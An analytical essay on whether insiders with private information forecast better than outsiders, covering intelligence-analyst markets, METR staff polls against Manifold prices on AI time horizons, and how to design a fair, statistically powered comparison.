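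The algorithm took each person's latest forecast and gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and promising results on psychological tests. It then moved the combined probability away from 50%. Nobody combined the analysts' forecasts this way. Leech and Yagudin think a similar algorithm might have greatly improved them, but nobody has tested this.

Goldstein and colleagues also chose the algorithm from about 20 after seeing the results. Choosing the best performer this way exaggerates its advantage, but probably not by much here, because several of the project's other methods were within 2% of it.

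The scoring may also have favoured the outsiders. Each question's score was an average over the days it was open. A forecaster who gave an event a high probability from the start did very well if it happened early, because the question then closed. If it didn't happen, months of lower forecasts diluted the early mistake, so forecasters could gain by exaggerating the chance of an early event. The project rewarded its survey forecasters according to this score, while traders in both markets earned points under Hanson's rule, which gave them no such incentive.

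The study also did not test superforecasters separately. The algorithm used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin got this wrong at first and corrected it after a reader objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, confirmed that the project had no market for superforecasters that year and acknowledged that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. They don't know where Ignatius got his figure. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his article came out.

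Good Judgment does have some indirect evidence in favour of superforecasters. The following year, the project gave superforecasters their own market, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the algorithm's. If the algorithm was still more accurate than the analysts that year, the superforecasters' market probably would have been too. But this inference combines comparisons from different years and on different questions, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions.

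The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their own fields. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, commented on the review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the value of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. If so, beating them would be weak evidence that outsiders can beat an analyst on the analyst's own subject.

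On 139 questions about world events, volunteers without secret information were about as accurate as cleared analysts when both groups used a market, and much more accurate when an algorithm combined the volunteers' forecasts. This is striking because many people would expect classified information to give the analysts a clear lead. According to a remark quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the classified market by 25% or 30%, roughly the margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own public market. That would make the two markets about equally accurate, which is consistent with the result on the 139 questions.

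Other comparisons of experts and outsiders don't show a large gap either. In what Leech and Yagudin considered the best study, health professionals and experienced forecasters performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension that compared a crowd of each group, the forecasters did only about 3% better.

### Information, skill and combination

An internal forecast can be more accurate because the staff have private information, because they are skilled forecasters, or because the organisation combines their answers well. Most of these studies changed at least two of these at once:

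| Comparison | Same information? | Same people? | Same method? | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's traders and its sales forecaster | No | No | No | Traders, possibly by chance |
| Analysts' market and intelligence reports | Roughly | No | No | Market, though disputed |
| Analysts' market and volunteers' market | No | No | Yes | About equal |
| Analysts' market and volunteers' algorithm | No | No | No | Algorithm |
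| Volunteers' market and volunteers' algorithm | Yes | Roughly | No | Algorithm |

The last row gives the clearest evidence on how the method of combining forecasts affects accuracy. The volunteers had similar information whether they traded or answered surveys, yet the algorithm beat their market by about as much as it beat the analysts' market. But some of that difference comes from skill, because the algorithm gave more weight to people with good records. A year later, the superforecasters' market did as well as the algorithm, so choosing good forecasters may work about as well as using a complicated formula.

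Averaging many forecasts could also explain the results at Ford, even if no trader had private information. Suppose each trader was as accurate as the company's forecaster and the correlation between any two traders' errors was 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of a large group of traders would then cut the mean squared error by almost 70%, far more than the 26% reduction at Ford. The typical trader was therefore probably much less accurate than the forecaster, or the traders shared many of the same errors.

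There is good evidence that forecasting skill exists and lasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years of a tournament. Individuals' accuracy was surprisingly consistent. People did better if they had higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge or a more open mind. Training and teamwork also helped. An organisation can therefore improve its forecasts by recording each person's accuracy and giving more weight to those who do well, although it needs enough settled questions to tell skill from luck.

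The value of private information is the hardest to measure. The closest test is a part of Stastny and Lehner's study that didn't involve the market, in which the five readers gave their own probabilities before and after reading each report. Their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 37 cases a reader moved away from what the report seemed to predict, and 32 of those changes were improvements. The reports apparently contained useful information, but their conclusions were often misleading. The readers were experienced analysts who probably knew some of the material already, so the test may understate how much secret information would help someone who had none.

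Google's project teams are a similar case, since their members had inside knowledge but made no extra money from it. Ruhl also cites experiments in which people gave information more weight just because it was secret. So when people with private information are hopeful about the outcome or trust the information too much, it may be worth much less than the betting scandals suggest.

An organisation can measure how much confidential information improves its own staff's forecasts. For each of several dozen questions, it could randomly choose half of a group of cleared employees to read the confidential file. Everyone would forecast on the same day without discussing the question, and the organiser would average each half's answers in the same way. Because the halves change from question to question, differences in skill should mostly cancel out. Any remaining gap between the Brier scores of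 those who read the file and those who didn't would be a fair estimate of how much the file helped.

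## Internal and public forecasts on AI questions

Showing that an AI organisation's staff forecast AI better than the public does would require asking both groups the same questions on the same dates and publishing the scores. GiveWell nearly did this for aid budgets, but there may be no such record for AI. METR's staff poll has not been scored yet, and the question Anthropic asked its employees about replacing junior researchers is still unresolved.

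The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI development, provides a partial substitute. Some of its staff entered an open survey about AI progress in 2025. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. All three were in the top tenth, but these are individual ranks, and only for staff who agreed to be named. The average of the staff's forecasts might have ranked higher or lower. Eli Lifland, one of the three Samotsvety authors who advised on corporate markets, kept his own forecasts anonymous because he settled the questions and chose the scoring method.

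The three employees did particularly well at forecasting scores on a benchmark of hacking tasks, where AI improved faster than most people expected, and public concern about AI, which rose less than most people expected. They did worst on two other benchmarks, where they expected too much progress. They don't work for an AI developer and presumably had little private information, so their success is better evidence of forecasting skill than of inside knowledge.

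### How well outsiders have forecast AI

Metaculus (2023) scored its forecasts on every settled question in its AI categories. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the median of its users' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. For 88 questions with numerical answers, Metaculus used a score that works like the Brier score averaged over every possible threshold. The users' median scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

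Some critics called the yes-or-no forecasts close to chance. Metaculus replied that even if its users' probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, they would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it. Nor can the score be compared with the 0.217 that Open Philanthropy's staff received on their grant predictions, because the questions were different.

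The Metaculus analysis also predates most current AI systems, and any such record leaves out questions that are still open. Some of the 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus were about outcomes more than six years away, and only 69 of the 111 had resolved clearly by June 2023.

The survey that the AI Futures Project's staff entered is more recent. The website AI Digest ran it and recruited forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were hardly typical of the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

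| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
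| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Forecasting was a little easier than the table suggests, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting values to 71.7% for SWE-bench Verified and 24% for FrontierMath. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. This suggests that expecting powerful AI soon, as many employees at organisations such as METR do, doesn't by itself make people much better or worse at forecasting the next year.

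The largest forecasting error was on revenue, and private information would have reduced it. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the companies' total was about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. An up-to-date figure, which the companies' finance staff had, would have removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from how fast revenue grew in 2025, which nobody could look up when the forecasts were made.

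Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, but OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so a poll of its safety staff would probably have done much better. A fourth question, on persuasion, was cancelled because OpenAI dropped that category.

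Outside panels have recently tended to expect too little progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to ask how well the best model would do on a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median forecast as 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The forecast for 2026 was much too low, although a reader pointed out that the jump in ability was smaller than it looked, because the score meant solving five of 15 problems and earlier models had already solved three between them.

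The LEAP panel's median forecasts for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, between 3 and 3.5 hours, quickly went out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. The experts' median of 3.4 hours implied one doubling about every seven months. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, the best model would pass 3.5 hours within another three weeks.

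Expertise in a subject does not seem to be enough to forecast more accurately than good generalists. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had been resolved, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The comparison did not test whether access to an AI company's private data improves forecasts.

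Real-money markets add little. Schwarz, who built Google's second internal market, examined Kalshi and Polymarket for Asterisk (2026). He found several dozen AI markets with $25 million in total trades, mostly on which company would have the best model on a given date. He thought they were too low in quality to inform decisions. Some of Kalshi's ran for only a week and relied on a website where users vote for the best model. Across all the topics he considered useful, markets with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days. He couldn't compare their accuracy with that of Manifold or Metaculus because the sites shared too few questions. Schwarz now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with these markets, but readers can easily check his complaint about the questions by reading them.

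### The METR poll beside Manifold's prices

Internal and public forecasts can be compared more closely on METR's time horizon, because Manifold's traders were betting on it when METR's staff answered their poll. The nearest available prices are from mid-December 2025, after someone had posted the staff's numbers under one of the markets. In *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, traders gave a 15% chance to a time horizon of 16 hours or more, while the staff average was 68%.

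More than half of that gap comes from the different end dates. The market covered models released by the end of August 2026, while the staff were forecasting to the end of December. Later market prices also differed widely between the two dates. In early February 2026, traders gave a 21% chance of 16 hours or more in the August market and, at about the same time, a 71% chance of more than 16 hours in Manifold's market for the end of the year.

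These prices can also be used to adjust the December ones. In February, the August market gave a 71% chance of passing about 10 hours, so traders seemed to expect the longest time horizon to grow by a factor of about 1.6, from 10 hours to 16, between August and the end of the year. If traders in December expected the same growth, their prices in the August market imply about a 43% chance of passing 16 hours by the end of 2026.

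The remaining gap between the staff and the public is 25 percentage points. Private information may explain some of it. A comment under Nikola's post about the poll shows that METR had not yet published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, which turned out to be 4 hours 49 minutes. Some of the staff may have already seen it or heard that it was high. Reaching the staff's implied median of 22 hours required a doubling every six months from that result, compared with every four and a half months from the best published result. The following spring, the LEAP experts assumed a similar doubling time of seven months.

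If this explanation is right, METR's staff had an advantage for a few weeks. By February, with the Opus 4.5 result public, traders gave 16 hours a slightly higher probability than the staff had. But the traders may have changed their estimates partly because they had read the staff's numbers. Each market also had only about 30 traders, so a few people could have moved the price a lot.

The staff never forecast the August question, but the traders' prices on it now look too low. Traders gave the event a 15% chance in December and 21% in February. If Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview counts, METR's May result of at least 16 hours means the event happened almost four months before the deadline.

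### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had come third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, raised her year-end forecast from 24 hours to over 100 hours. She made the first forecast on 14 January 2026, around the time she joined METR. Within weeks, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that it was much too conservative.

Cotra changed her mind after seeing Claude Opus 4.6's results. METR's test set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

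Opus 4.6 also surprised Manifold's traders. Early in 2026, apparently before METR measured it, they gave a 17% chance that the best model released by the end of February would have a time horizon of 8 hours or more. By 8 March they gave 92% to the range from 8 to 16 hours, which includes METR's corrected estimate of 12 hours.

Fitting a smooth curve through the three percentiles in Cotra's January forecast gives approximate probabilities for the two thresholds in the staff poll:

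| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Date | Over 16 hours | Over 32 hours | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff poll | Late 2025 | 68% | 29% | 22 hours |
| Manifold's August market, adjusted to December | Mid-December 2025 | 43% | not estimated | 14 hours |
| Cotra | 14 January 2026 | about 77% | about 32% | 24 hours |
| Manifold's year-end market | Early February 2026 | 71% | 23% | 20 hours |

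By early February, the public market was close to both internal forecasts. Everyone had started from the same METR chart, so this agreement did little to confirm the forecasts. If the trend was about to steepen, all three would be too low, and averaging them wouldn't correct the error.

Her revision also shows how quickly a published insider forecast can go out of date. Anyone who quoted her figure of 24 hours in March was using a number she had already abandoned. The evidence behind the change was mostly public by then, so an outsider with no contacts at METR could have made the same adjustment.

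In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of 2026, with no humans needed. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6 came out, she again thought 10% was about right, though she raised some of her other forecasts.

She also doubted that time horizons would keep their meaning once they reached several weeks. People can split a month-long software project into parts and work on them in parallel, which they can't do with an hour-long bug fix. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up. One of her colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead of how long one person would. Anyone writing a question about a 100-hour time horizon would need to say whether it means one person's time or a large team's.

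### A fair test

A fair comparison of internal and public forecasts requires identically worded questions. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* matches a question in AI Digest's 2026 survey and uses the same method to calculate the answer. An organisation could ask its staff the same question and compare their forecasts with those of Manifold users and survey respondents.

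The staff and public forecasts also need to come from the same date. Alur and colleagues point out that a crowd's forecasts can't be recovered later if nobody collects them when a test begins. The organiser should therefore save the public price when the staff poll closes, before publishing the staff's numbers. Staff should answer before looking at that price. One person should settle both versions of each question, using the same rule for cancelling it.

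The organiser then subtracts the staff's Brier score from the public's on each question. Suppose the staff say 68% and the public says 45%. If the event happens, the staff score 0.10 and the public 0.30, a difference of 0.20 in the staff's favour. If it doesn't, the staff score 0.46 and the public 0.20, a difference of 0.26 against them. Pairing the scores removes much of the noise from some questions being harder than others.

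Suppose the average difference is m and the differences have a standard deviation of s. A 95% confidence interval excludes zero when the number of independent questions, n, is greater than

(1.96 × s / m)²

For an average advantage of 0.02 and a spread of 0.15, this gives

(1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216

An advantage of 0.02 is not trivial. If the staff always said 57%, the public always said 43%, and 57% of the events happened, the staff's forecasts would match the actual rate exactly, but their advantage would be only 0.02, with a spread of about 0.14. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that correcting the calibration of AI systems in Metaculus's forecasting tournaments improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by a similar amount, 0.016.

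If the true advantage is 0.02, the advantage measured on 216 questions will be smaller than that about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. The organiser needs about 441 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage.

AI questions also tend to be related, because one strong new model can settle several benchmark questions at once. Suppose the questions come in groups of six, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The organiser then needs

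1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5

times as many questions, which raises the 216 to 756. An organisation that settled 20 a quarter would take more than nine years to reach that number.

The public records are far smaller. The gap between Metaculus's two AI forecasts was 0.025 on 64 questions. If the spread was also 0.15, the 95% interval for that gap ran from −0.012 to 0.062, so the weighted forecast may have been ahead by luck. AI Digest's 2025 survey had only 11 questions, and one of them had no outcome because OpenAI dropped a category.

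A smaller organisation can make the test more practical by using only questions where staff and the public disagree strongly. If staff say 65%, the public says 35% and the staff's probability is correct, about 39 independent questions are enough. The organiser has to set the selection rule before any outcomes are known, for example by including every question where the two forecasts differ by at least 25 percentage points. The result would apply only to such questions, but those are where a manager most needs to know whom to believe.

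### When employees bet in public

Staff should be able to beat public forecasts most easily on AI release dates, but public market prices on these questions may already reflect what some employees know. The Information reported that the winning Polymarket bets on an OpenAI release by 13 December 2025 were placed within about a week of the GPT-5.2 launch. The bets added to suspicions that people with private information about OpenAI and Google were using the site.

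Suppose a company's staff give a 95% chance that it will release a model by Friday, while the public market price is 40%. An employee then bets on the release and pushes the price to 80%. If the company releases the model on time, the staff's advantage in Brier score is 0.36 against the earlier price but only 0.04 against the later one. The advantage shrinks because the later price includes what the employee knew, not because the public has become better at forecasting.

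Insiders can also make money without making the public price much more accurate. If the four accounts that bet before GPT-5.2 paid an average of 50 cents for shares that paid out a dollar, they needed to bet only about $13,000 to make their $13,000 profit. In a market with millions of dollars in other bets, that might hardly have moved the price. Suspicious bets therefore don't show that a public price is as good as an internal one.

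A comparison of internal and public forecasts of release dates should use market prices from several times, perhaps 90, 30 and seven days before the deadline. Internal forecasts probably have the largest advantage one to three months ahead, when staff know the schedule but few have a reason to bet yet. In the final week, public prices may catch up through leaks, test versions and announcements as well as bets. The advantage is probably smaller several years ahead, when the company itself doesn't know the date.

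Bans on staff betting could make internal forecasts look better compared with public ones. Many companies already forbid employees to trade shares on confidential information, and The Information found that more of them were making sure these rules also covered prediction markets. OpenAI has dismissed an employee for this kind of trading, and the Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in May 2026 faces possible criminal penalties. If these penalties keep insiders away, public market prices on release dates should become less accurate. The advantage of internal forecasts would then grow even if staff forecast no better than before.

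Staff with access to data like the engineer's would get an excellent Brier score without predicting much. An organiser comparing forecasts should therefore leave out questions that someone in the poll can settle by opening a file, or at least score them separately.

Anyone who sees an internal market's price on a release date could use it to bet on Polymarket, which is another reason to use a private poll for unannounced products.

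### How much weight to give a quoted number

Suppose that in December 2025 someone had read that METR's staff gave a 68% chance of passing 16 hours, and had also seen an outside estimate of 45%, close to the 43% implied by Manifold's prices. The geometric mean of odds is one way to combine the two, and it is easiest to weight when calculated as an average of log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log odds are 0.754 for 68% and −0.201 for 45%. With equal weights, the average is

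(0.754 − 0.201) / 2 ≈ 0.277

which corresponds to 57%. If the outside estimate gets three times as much weight as the inside one, the average is

0.25 × 0.754 + 0.75 × (−0.201) ≈ 0.038

or 51%. Reversing those weights gives 63%, which might suit a question about the organisation's own release date.

The weights should depend partly on who decided to publish the number. A company might run five staff polls on similar questions and quote only the highest result. If chance alone makes each poll vary by about 10 points, the highest of the five will be about 12 points too high on average, so a quoted 68% might really be 56%. A company that publishes all its polls, or says beforehand which one it will publish, avoids this problem. Jurkovic posted METR's result casually, and METR had no obvious reason to prefer a high number. An AI developer that released a similar figure just before raising money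 would deserve more suspicion.

Once there are about ten respondents, their number matters less than people tend to think, because colleagues share many of their errors. Readers learn more from knowing who the respondents were and whether they expected faster progress than the rest of the staff, as METR's respondents may have.

The outside forecast also needs scrutiny. Manifold's 15% came from about 30 traders using play money, and converting it into an estimate for December required an assumption about growth. Some traders had also read the staff poll, so the market price already partly reflected the inside view. But METR's staff may have known about an important unpublished result. Equal weights for the poll and the market seem reasonable for December. By February the result was public and the poll was about two months old, so there was little reason to give the poll more than a quarter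 of the weight.

The exact question can affect the combined estimate more than the weights do. The 68% forecast was conditional on METR still reporting a comparable number. The August market has a similar condition, since Manifold may cancel it if METR's new tests are too different, so it is fair to combine 68% with the adjusted 45%. Starting from 41%, the staff's rough probability without that condition, would give an equal-weight average of 43%, which is 14 points too low. Changing the weights from equal to one to three moves the correct average by only 6 points. If a news story quotes a staff probability without the exact question, it is safer to find the original wording before giving the number any weight.
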